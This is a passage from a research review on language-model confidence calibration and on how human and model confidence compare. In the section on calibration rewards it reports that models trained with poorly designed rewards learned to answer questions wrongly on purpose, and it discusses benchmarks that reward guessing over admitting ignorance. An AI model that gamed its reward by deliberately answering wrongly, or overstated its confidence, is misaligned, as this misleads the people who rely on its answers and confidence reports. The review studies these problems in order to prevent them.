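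From these steps, they conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated on a type of question if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers would be distributed across the categories. They describe such a model as one that "knows" its own distribution, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. For example, a model that would answer "Paris" 60% of the time and "Rome" 40% of the time needs only some internal representation of that split before it starts to write.

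### What the tests found

The conjecture makes three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained on preferences or rewards need not be, because their training no longer uses the logarithmic penalty. Calibration should also often fail when a model works through a problem in writing, because the model usually can't predict the result before doing the work.

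Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets were mathematical, one with grade-school word problems and one mainly with competition problems. The other two were trivia and factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. Each prompt included five examples that showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a sentence, or, for mathematics, written-out reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right.

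Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had found in 2022 that calibration improved with size, and that the probabilities large models gave to the options were well calibrated.

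Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. OpenAI had reported the same pattern in 2023 for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues examined the cause more closely by comparing three versions of one model, Mistral 7B. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further on example conversations with the same logarithmic penalty. Calibration was much worse in the version also trained on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The theory predicts this result, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

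Simple arithmetic suggests why rewarding right answers would have this effect. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and that these are also the answers' chances of being right. Its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. If it always gave the first answer, it would be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards only correctness therefore pushes the model towards always giving the first answer, and its semantic confidence rises to 100% while its accuracy rises only to 60%.

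Writing out their reasoning made base models *under*confident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but many of the 50 attempts at each problem went wrong. If 30 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers, semantic confidence is only 60%, even though the most common answer is right. The mismatch arises partly from the definition, since the test scores accuracy on the most common answer but measures confidence as the share of attempts that gave it. The same base models were well calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately.

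To check the mechanism more directly, the researchers added a small trainable component to five base models from the Qwen2.5 family. For each of the three answer styles on the grade-school problems, they trained it to predict the spread of the model's own final answers from the question alone. Where the component predicted the spread well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The failures were the cases with written-out reasoning and one case of direct answering, in which the 0.5-billion-parameter model replied in sentences. So very small models can fail after all, and this one failed where the theory predicts it would. Fifteen cases on one set of questions are weak evidence for a general mechanism, though they fit it well.

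The conjecture is also limited to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where people often write the wrong answer. Most people use post-trained chatbots, many of which reason at length before they reply, rather than base models that answer at once. The theory gives no reason to expect these chatbots to be calibrated.

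### Where the meanings and the right answers come from

In these experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues determined which answers meant the same thing without relying on the model being tested. For the mathematics questions, software could usually compare the final numbers. For the others, they used a separate post-trained model, Qwen3-14B, to shorten long answers and judge whether two were equivalent, as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" are.

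Changing the judge can change the confidence even if the model stays the same. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998, and their method treated these as different meanings. Suppose six answers out of ten give only the year and four give the full date. The semantic confidence is 60% if the judge treats the two as different meanings and 100% if it treats them as the same. Which judge is better depends on whether the person asking needs the day.

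Judges differ widely from study to study. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to recognise when one sentence implies another, and found that it agreed with their own labels on 92.7% of 300 answers for one question set and 95.5% for another. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting false answers, replaced that model because it would not run on the available software. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) turned each answer into a list of numbers and grouped answers whose lists had a similarity above 0.75. A different threshold would have produced different groups, and so different values for the language model's uncertainty.

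The right answers also come from outside the tested model, which supplies only the probabilities. People or other software compiled an answer key for each question set, and the researchers put each answer in the key through the same collapsing function.

That is still a substantial contribution. The judge compares answers with one another without access to the correct one, so it probably isn't the source of the match between confidence and accuracy. But the judge supplies the categories, and the theorem would apply equally well to categories unrelated to meaning. When Nakkiran and colleagues call a model calibrated about meanings, they mean that its probabilities match its accuracy once a judge that can already recognise when answers mean the same thing has sorted them.

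A model's own statements may also not reflect how much its answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues joke that language models know what they don't know, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know." *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activity, which would avoid the need for repeated sampling. Researchers also have to add these classifiers to the model.

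### Calibration, guessing and grading

A well-calibrated model can still make things up. A base model that has never seen someone's birthday might give every date about the same probability, 1 in 365. It is then perfectly calibrated, but whichever date it writes is almost certainly wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified setting. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

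They conclude that a post-trained model *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it ought to write "I don't know" where the training text would have had a date. Some of the loss of calibration after post-training could therefore be an improvement. The overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured is harder to justify, because those models kept giving the same answers, which were often wrong.

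*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models keep guessing after post-training because of how people grade them. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can gain a point but never lose one, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance. On SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions that Nakkiran and colleagues also used, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

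Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. All four models made fewer errors but also got fewer questions right, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would have had a reason to reject the remedy.

They propose that graders state the penalty for errors in the question itself. In the answer-or-pass format described earlier, a wrong answer lost two points, so answering improved the expected score only when the chance of being right was above two-thirds. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only when that chance is above *t*.

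The argument shows convincingly that accuracy scores reward guessing. Overconfidence needs a further explanation, because a model could guess and state only 10% confidence without changing its accuracy score. Such grading rewards neither exaggerated nor accurate statements of confidence.

### Rewards that restore calibration

Developers can supply that reason by making part of the reward depend on the confidence a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, answer and then write down its confidence *q*. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

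$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. On its own it would be a poor reward, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The first term has to outweigh this incentive. If the chance of being right is *p* and the model states *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which is *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

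The scheme fails if the logarithmic score, which is also proper, replaces the Brier score. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table compares the model's expected reward for giving that answer honestly with its reward for giving a deliberately wrong one.

| Reward | Best answer, stating 60% | Wrong on purpose, stating about 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | −0.24 | 0 |
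| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.07 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.36 | 0 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this can happen in practice. Models trained on ordinary question sets with badly designed rewards learned to answer some questions wrongly on purpose. Rewards that met the paper's conditions for preventing this behaviour were resistant to it. The researchers also designed some rewards to punish slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, and others to do the reverse. The trained models tended to lean towards the error that was punished less.

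Their theory also connects these rewards to the grading that Kalai and colleagues propose. A quiz can penalise wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*) and have the model state its confidence before the examiner draws *t* at random. The answer then counts only if the model's confidence is above *t*. If the examiner draws low values of *t* more often than high ones, with density 2(1 − *t*), the average score for a stated confidence *q* is 1 − (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and −*q*² when it is wrong, which is the reward Damani and colleagues used. Tan and colleagues prove that a quiz of this type never gives a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, however the examiner weights the penalties.

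Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They compared their reward with one for correctness alone, and tested the models trained with each reward on six other question sets.

| | Correctness only | Correctness plus Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error, training task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
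| Accuracy, other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Expected calibration error, other tasks | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Discrimination, other tasks | 0.50 | 0.68 |

On the training task, calibration became nearly perfect with almost no loss of accuracy. On other tasks, calibration error halved but was still large. Much of what the model learned about its reliability was therefore specific to one kind of question. It also sometimes stated high confidence in several competing answers, so that the total exceeded 100%.

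The model reasoned about its uncertainty in writing before it stated a number, which helped a little. Asking the correctness-only model to do the same reduced its calibration error on the training task from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without that step, so most of the gain came from the reward.

These results are compatible with the finding that reasoning spoils calibration, because the two experiments measure different things. Semantic confidence depends on how a model's answers vary when it starts again from the question. Damani and colleagues measured the confidence a model states after reasoning its way to one answer. By that point the reasoning has usually settled what the answer will be, so token probabilities are of little use for estimating accuracy. In the correctness-only model, the average probability of the answer's tokens had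 a calibration error of 0.36, about as bad as that of the stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) continues this line of work with a reward that uses the confidence a model states in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Which reading looks best

Researchers have disagreed for years about which measure of a model's confidence to trust. Some found stated confidence better calibrated than token probability, others found the reverse, at least for less common questions, and others preferred answer agreement. Kim and Kang suggest that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers take the measurements. They found that an answer's token probability depends heavily on the text before it, then asked whether that text also changes which measure performs best.

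They compared stated confidence with token probabilities taken after the bare question and after the original prompt, for 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. In 8 of the 20, switching between the two sets of token probabilities changed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower expected calibration error. On average, the difference between the two measures changed by 0.287, nearly as much as the initial difference of 0.304.

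Token probabilities were too low in 18 comparisons after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. Which prompt looks better calibrated therefore depends mostly on how hard the questions are, since higher probabilities are closer to the model's actual accuracy when the questions are easy.

Discrimination rose from 0.57 after the bare question to 0.76 after the original prompt. It would have stayed the same if the prompt had only raised or lowered all the numbers together. Stated confidence scored 0.70, so the choice of prompt would change a researcher's conclusion about which measure better separates right answers from wrong ones. The effect was weaker in base models but also appeared in four larger post-trained models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

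Kim and Kang's token score covers only one wording of each answer, so the result does not apply directly to semantic confidence. But semantic confidence also depends on settings, including the worked examples in the prompt and the temperature. A temperature below 1, for example, could raise the model's semantic confidence without changing its most likely answer or its measured accuracy.

Most of the change that Kim and Kang found came from the instruction in the prompt. Adding a request for a short guess to the bare question reversed the average result for discrimination, even though the request did not mention confidence.

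## Human and machine confidence on the same questions

People's apparent calibration also depends on how the question is asked. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) cites research in which people showed little general overconfidence when they chose between two answers, but a lot when they had to give a range of values that probably contained the right one. A fair comparison between people and models therefore needs the same questions in the same form, but many studies of models include no people.

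### How people judge their own answers

Part of a person's confidence comes from the strength of the evidence for the answer. Psychologists often model this with signal detection theory, which represents the evidence as a single number. Suppose someone reads sentences and has to decide whether each comes from speech or from writing. Positive evidence favours speech and negative evidence favours writing. Over many sentences, the evidence follows a bell curve centred on 1 for spoken sentences and on −1 for written ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the two kinds are equally common and she answers "speech" whenever the evidence *x* is above zero, the chance that her answer is right is

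$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2|x|}}$$

This is 73% when *x* is 0.5 and 95% when *x* is 1.5, and an ideal judge would report exactly these numbers.

People also judge how confident to be from cues that tend to go with being right. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, use Koriat's division of these cues into three kinds. Some concern the task, such as how hard a type of word is to memorise. Others concern the circumstances, such as an item's position in a list, since people remember the end better than the middle. The rest come from the experience of answering, such as how easily an answer came to mind. Ease and familiarity can mislead, so someone may feel sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia only because it is a well-known city that comes to mind easily.

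People can also reassess a choice after making it. In Fleming and Daw's model, confidence draws on a signal that is related to the evidence behind the choice but not identical to it. This explains how somebody can press the wrong key and immediately know it was wrong. Her confidence in that answer is below 50%, which would make no sense if she used only the evidence that led her to choose it.

### Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect

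On most kinds of task, people's average confidence is higher than their accuracy. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that this overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

Some of the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, can be a statistical artefact. If someone answers 100 questions, says she is 75% confident every time and gets 75 right, she is perfectly calibrated. But if a researcher then labels the 25 questions she missed "hard" and the rest "easy", she appears overconfident by 75 percentage points on the hard questions and underconfident by 25 on the easy ones. Real studies define difficulty less crudely, but any measure based on the same answers will count some bad luck as difficulty.

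Measuring difficulty independently doesn't remove the effect if people can only partly tell how hard a question is. Suppose a person's chance of being right is 50% on one quiz, 70% on another and 90% on a third, and her average confidence is 60%, 70% and 80%. She is overconfident by 10 points on the hardest quiz and underconfident by 10 on the easiest, even though she has no general tendency to overestimate herself. Michael and colleagues regard this sort of explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, as the simplest. Psychologists have also proposed explanations based on vanity or wishful thinking, which this one doesn't require.

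Some groups do much better than average. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that American weather forecasters' rain probabilities came close to how often it actually rained. These forecasters give probabilities daily and soon find out whether it rained. In the forecasting tournaments on world politics that Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran from 2011, about an hour of training in probability improved volunteers' Brier scores. The comparisons below mostly involved ordinary online participants, so they don't show how models would do against trained forecasters.

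### Five tests of people and chatbots

Cash and colleagues gave the same five tasks to people and to chatbots, using whichever versions were free to the public at the time.

| Task | Date | People | Models (number of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of American football games | Nov 2023–Jan 2024 | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5 (9), Bard (10) |
| Winners of nine Oscars | Mar 2024 | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra (15 each) |
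| Naming 20 quick sketches | May–June 2024 | 164 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash (30 each) |
| 22 trivia questions | Jan–Feb 2025 | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku (100 each) |
| 30 questions about one university | Mar 2025 | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku (100 each) |

The trivia answers were hard to look up. One question was whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 had). The university questions, such as whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's, relied on unpublished data. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score at the end. For the last three tasks, they also estimated their score beforehand, after a few practice questions.

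For both people and models, average confidence in the predictions was not far from actual performance. People predicted 60.6% of the football games correctly and had expected to get 58.7% right. ChatGPT's accuracy was 66.4% against an estimate of 67.1%, and Bard's was 56.7% against 65.7%. For the Oscars, people named an average of 3.65 winners and had expected to name 4.29, while Gemini's average of 6.13 matched its estimate.

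In such averages, one participant's overestimate can cancel out another's underestimate, so Cash and colleagues also measured how far each participant's estimate was from that participant's score. This table gives the average difference, in number of questions, for estimates made before and after the task.

| | Sketches | Trivia | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
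| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

Gemini did worst on the sketches. It predicted it would recognise 10.0 of the 20, recognised 0.9, and afterwards estimated it had recognised 14.4. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Oppenheimer suggests that people notice whether a task felt hard and that chatbots seem to lack that feeling. Carnegie Mellon University's press release on the study, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust.

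People's estimates clearly improved only on the sketches. Their improvement on the university questions was of borderline significance, and they did not improve on trivia. Claude Haiku's estimates improved on both of its tasks, so the contrast between people and language models is less sharp.

Much of the pattern depends on which way the estimates moved. People's average estimate fell after all three tasks, and Haiku's fell after both of the tasks it did. The average estimates of ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet rose every time. Lowering an estimate makes it more accurate only if it started too high. On trivia, people expected 11.2 right answers and got 11.5, so their first estimate was already close. Afterwards they estimated 9.7, which is below the 11 they could expect from tossing a coin.

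The sketches are better evidence that people learn from doing a task. People's average estimate fell by only 0.23 on them, and lowering everybody's estimate by that amount could have shortened the average distance by 0.23 at most. The distance shrank by 0.59, so different people must have changed their estimates by different amounts, and on the whole in the right direction. Each of the models' improvements is smaller than the change in that model's average estimate, so an equal change to all of the model's estimates could explain it.

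The models' estimates of their own scores, made before and after the tasks, were more accurate than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally accurate in 4 and less accurate in 7. Both Claude models were more accurate than people in every comparison. But a hundred runs of one chatbot are less informative than a hundred people, because the chatbot tends to give similar answers each time. The newest of these models date from early 2025, before long reasoning became standard.

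How people and chatbots compare on discrimination depends on how researchers combine the data. Suppose one person says 70% when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, and another says 90% and 80%. Each person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If we pool their answers, discrimination drops from 1 to 0.75, because the second person's wrong answers get higher numbers than the first person's right ones. Pooling probably lowers a chatbot's discrimination less, since its runs tend to use the scale similarly.

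With pooled answers, the models discriminated better than people in 6 of 14 comparisons and worse in none. When Cash and colleagues calculated discrimination for each participant and then averaged, the models were better in 4, worse in 4 and about equal in 6. Claude Sonnet discriminated better than people on trivia (0.66 to 0.55) but worse on the university questions (0.53 to 0.57). Discrimination was fairly high for everyone only on the sketches, at 0.83 for people and 0.77 for ChatGPT.

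### Whether confidence follows difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested for the hard-easy effect with a life expectancy task. Models stated 34.2% confidence that their answers were within one year, when the real chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. Difficulty was calculated from life tables rather than from the models' answers, so bad luck could not make a question seem harder than it was. Each question also stated the margin, so the models had information about how hard it was. The remaining explanation is that their confidence changed too little with difficulty.

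Models differed greatly in how weakly their confidence responded to difficulty. The researchers calculated how much overconfidence rose as the best achievable accuracy fell. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all.

| Average on the life-expectancy task | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
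|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |

Claude Haiku 3, a chat model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996. On average it stated about 80% confidence whatever the margin, but its real chance of being right was 53%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, had a slope of only 0.053. The chat and reasoning models were almost equally accurate, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference in calibration. But the reasoning models were generally larger and newer, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Michael and colleagues compare reasoning to having people think about why they might be wrong, which reduces their overconfidence.

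The other question sets also show the hard-easy effect. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, where only 58.6% of answers were right. All but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on science and reading questions. Chat models also gave a multiple of 5% on the life-expectancy task 91.4% of the time, much as people prefer round numbers. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hard-easy effect is larger in models than in people.

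In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, on physics, chemistry and biology questions from high-school to expert level. They compared the results with data from people that Don Moore and Paul Healy had published in 2008. The models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did. Claude's accuracy, for example, fell from 89.7% on high-school biology to 28.9% on expert physics, but its confidence hardly changed, so its calibration error rose from 2 to 56 points. However, the original questions were no longer available, so the people and the models answered different ones, which could explain part of the gap.

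Xu and colleagues also asked the models how many of ten questions they could answer, without having them answer any. This reduced Claude's calibration error on expert physics to 17 points but raised it to 11 on high-school biology. For Claude and Llama, the method mainly lowered confidence regardless of difficulty. Only GPT-4o became noticeably more sensitive to difficulty.

In another experiment, the models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an "expert" than as a "layman", although their accuracy was about the same. Their confidence also followed stereotypes about race, gender and age. For example, it was lower for female personas. Stated confidence therefore cannot depend on accuracy alone.

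Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the experiment on guessing authors' ages, DeepSeek V4 gave an average confidence of 88.0 with a standard deviation of only 5.2 points. Confidence that varies so little can hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. However, the task was narrow and no people took part.

### Comparing judges who differ in accuracy

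A judge who knows more will usually also discriminate better between her right and wrong answers, even if she is no better at judging herself. In the example of spoken and written sentences, the two bell curves were 2 standard deviations apart. Psychologists call this distance *d′* ("d-prime") and estimate it from a person's answers:

$$d' = z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the share of spoken sentences she calls spoken, and *F* is the share of written sentences she calls spoken. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If *H* is 84% and *F* is 16%, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) is about 1 − (−1), or 2.

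Now compare her with someone whose *d′* is only 1. Suppose both make perfect use of their evidence when they state their confidence.

| | *d′* = 1 | *d′* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% |
| Best possible discrimination | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The second judge's discrimination is higher only because her evidence is better. When she makes a mistake, her evidence has usually fallen just on the wrong side of zero, so she isn't very confident. A researcher who looked only at discrimination would wrongly conclude that she is better at judging her own accuracy.

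In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced a correction based on *meta-d′*, the *d′* an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing *meta-d′* by the actual *d′* gives the M-ratio. If the judge with a *d′* of 2 had a confidence discrimination of only 0.66, her ratings would be about as good as those of an ideal judge with a *d′* of 1, and her M-ratio would be about 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that she used all the evidence behind her choices when rating her confidence. The ratio can exceed 1 if she gathers more evidence after choosing, such as by taking a second look.

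Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, calculated M-ratios for three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether somebody had deleted a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each task used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences, which made the estimates precise.

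The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings captured much but never all of the available information. Discrimination was closely correlated with *d′* (rank correlation 0.9). GPT-5 and DeepSeek discriminated better on some tasks than on others, but their M-ratios didn't differ significantly between tasks. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but it discriminated less well because its *d′* was lower.

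Servajean and Servajean tested no people, so their figures can't be used to tell whether these models judge themselves better than people do. Cash and colleagues tested both, but compared discrimination without correcting for accuracy. On trivia, Claude Sonnet got 16.2 of 22 questions right and people got 11.5, which is close to guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has little basis for telling good guesses from bad ones, so Sonnet's better discrimination there is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. The sketch task allows a fairer comparison because ChatGPT and people were about equally accurate, and people discriminated slightly better when each participant counted separately.

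Recent work has challenged the assumption that the M-ratio is fully independent of accuracy. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applied *meta-d′* to models using differently designed confidence scales, and Servajean and Servajean note that changing the number of levels on the scale can alter the result. The method also requires a choice between two options.

This ratio can't be used for open questions, as Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. Without two options there is no separate *d′* to divide by, and forcing the calculation produces ratios near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli instead measured how much the model's token probabilities reduce uncertainty about whether its answer is right. For four small open models from 2024, the reduction was between 15% and 30% on trivia questions. More accurate models did not reliably have more informative confidence.

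An earlier version of the paper reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that result after finding that the marking software often rejected right answers inside longer sentences. It had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Marking errors, whether made by people or software, affect any comparison of confidence with accuracy.

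### Doubting the same questions

Cash and colleagues tested whether models' confidence was low on the same questions as people's. For each question, they averaged confidence over all the people and over all the runs of each model.

On the sketches, people's average confidence correlated at 0.88 with ChatGPT's and 0.48 with Gemini's. On the university questions, the correlations with the four models ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. On trivia, they were only 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.19 for Haiku, 0.37 for Gemini and 0.46 for Sonnet, although most pairs of models agreed more closely with each other than with people.

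One possible reason is that a bad sketch is hard for everybody, while a trivia question is hard only for those who haven't come across the facts. People and models come across different facts. Nobody could look up the university data, so on those questions people and models may both have relied on the same general impressions, such as which teams tend to get good grades.

Other experiments compare a model's uncertainty with people's on texts or images that people have labelled. They mostly find weaker agreement.

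- *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared how widely people and models spread their answers when naming the emotion in a text. Rank correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24 for four general models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A much older type of model that had trained on human emotion labels reached 0.47.
- *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) tested 13 models on whether a statement follows from a text or a picture. The median correlation with human uncertainty was 0.235 for texts and 0.147 for pictures.
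- *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had three small models score educational assessments. All three stated lower confidence where human raters had disagreed, but the drop ranged from 0.909 to 0.833 for Claude Haiku down to 0.994 to 0.980 for Gemini Lite.

These correlations probably understate the agreement somewhat. Such datasets often have only a few annotators per item, so the measured disagreement is partly due to chance. Cash and colleagues averaged over more than a hundred people, which removes most of that noise. Disagreement within a group is also an imperfect guide to how unsure each member is. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) therefore also compares model uncertainty with the time people take to answer, which can reveal hesitation even when everyone agrees.

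Opinion questions have no right answers, so neither people nor models can be unsure merely because they lack a fact. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* compared over 500,000 human responses to 38 such questions from the Pew Research Center with the uncertainty of Llama and Mistral models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Of the individual measures, the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched human disagreement best, though it matched less well in larger models. Predictions from a formula combining several measures had a correlation of about 0.5 with human disagreement on questions not used to fit it. With so few questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7.

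Models can learn to reproduce people's uncertainty if their training data include it. Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 people label handwritten and computer-generated digits, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The researchers turned the answers for each image into a *soft label*, such as 70% for a 7 and 30% for a 1, and trained small image classifiers on these labels.

For one classifier trained with soft labels on the ambiguous computer-generated digits, the rank correlation between its confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.72. The correlation was −0.38 when the classifier was trained on the majority's choice alone, and −0.10 when it was trained on labels from another model. Soft labels also brought the classifiers' probabilities closer to people's on new images. These were tiny networks that recognise digits, so the experiment shows that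 this kind of learning is possible, but not that it would work as well for language.

### What copying people would do to calibration

People are often overconfident, so it might seem that a model that copied their confidence would inherit the fault. But calibration compares confidence with the model's *own* accuracy. If the model attaches people's average confidence to its own answers, then

$$\text{model's overconfidence}=\text{people's overconfidence}-(\text{model's accuracy}-\text{people's accuracy})$$

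If people are overconfident by 5 percentage points, a model that copies their confidence but is 20 points more accurate will be underconfident by 15 points.

Cash and colleagues published scores that make it possible to check what would have happened in their experiments if each model had reported people's average estimate after the task instead of its own.

| | Right answers | Model's own estimate | People's estimate |
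|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sketches | 12.5 | 16.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini, trivia | 9.8 | 16.5 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT, university | 16.3 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet, trivia | 16.2 | 15.1 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet, university | 19.3 | 20.3 | 16.7 |

Judged by average scores, copying human confidence would have brought the models' estimates of their own scores closer to the truth in 7 of the 14 model-task pairings. It would have nearly eliminated the error in some of the cases where ChatGPT and Gemini were badly overconfident, but it would have made Claude Sonnet's estimates much worse, because Sonnet was more accurate than people and already estimated its score fairly well. As models overtake people on more kinds of question, copying human confidence should increasingly make them underconfident.

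Confidence copied from people could still help identify a model's individual errors, but only if the model and people tend to get the same questions wrong. On the sketches, people's accuracy and ChatGPT's had a correlation of 0.87 across words, so people's doubts would have been a good guide to many of ChatGPT's mistakes. On trivia, the correlations between people's accuracy and the models' were between 0.05 and 0.21, so people's doubts would have been almost no help in predicting the models' mistakes. People were also barely better than chance at telling their own right answers on trivia from their wrong ones.

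Copying human confidence makes more sense where the right answer is a human judgement, such as which digit a scrawl looks like or which emotion a message conveys. If 70% of people read a scrawl as a 7 and 30% read it as a 1, a model that gives the same probabilities is calibrated about how the next person will read it, though it may still be wrong about which digit the writer meant.

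## Whether a model's stated confidence is self-assessment or imitation

The digit classifiers copied people's uncertainty because researchers trained them to. Chatbots might copy it without anyone intending them to, since their training text is full of people saying how sure they are. Careful writers state famous facts flatly and hedge obscure ones. A model that learned this pattern might write "95%" after naming the capital of France and "60%" after giving the population of a small town in 1850, without checking either answer. Its confidence would look well calibrated as long as it tended to get wrong the same questions that people find hard.

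A model could also learn which questions language models in general tend to get wrong. That would be knowledge about difficulty, like a teacher's knowledge of which questions a class finds hard. Stated confidence is self-assessment in the ordinary sense only if it depends on the model's own answer or abilities. Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition in language models cites studies on both sides and calls the matter unclear.

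### Where copied confidence would fail

To tell copying from self-assessment, researchers need questions that are easy for people and hard for a model, or the reverse. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) used arithmetic questions. OpenAI's GPT-3 outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at questions like 2 × 3 × 7. If it had copied people's confidence, it would have stated near certainty about products it often got wrong.

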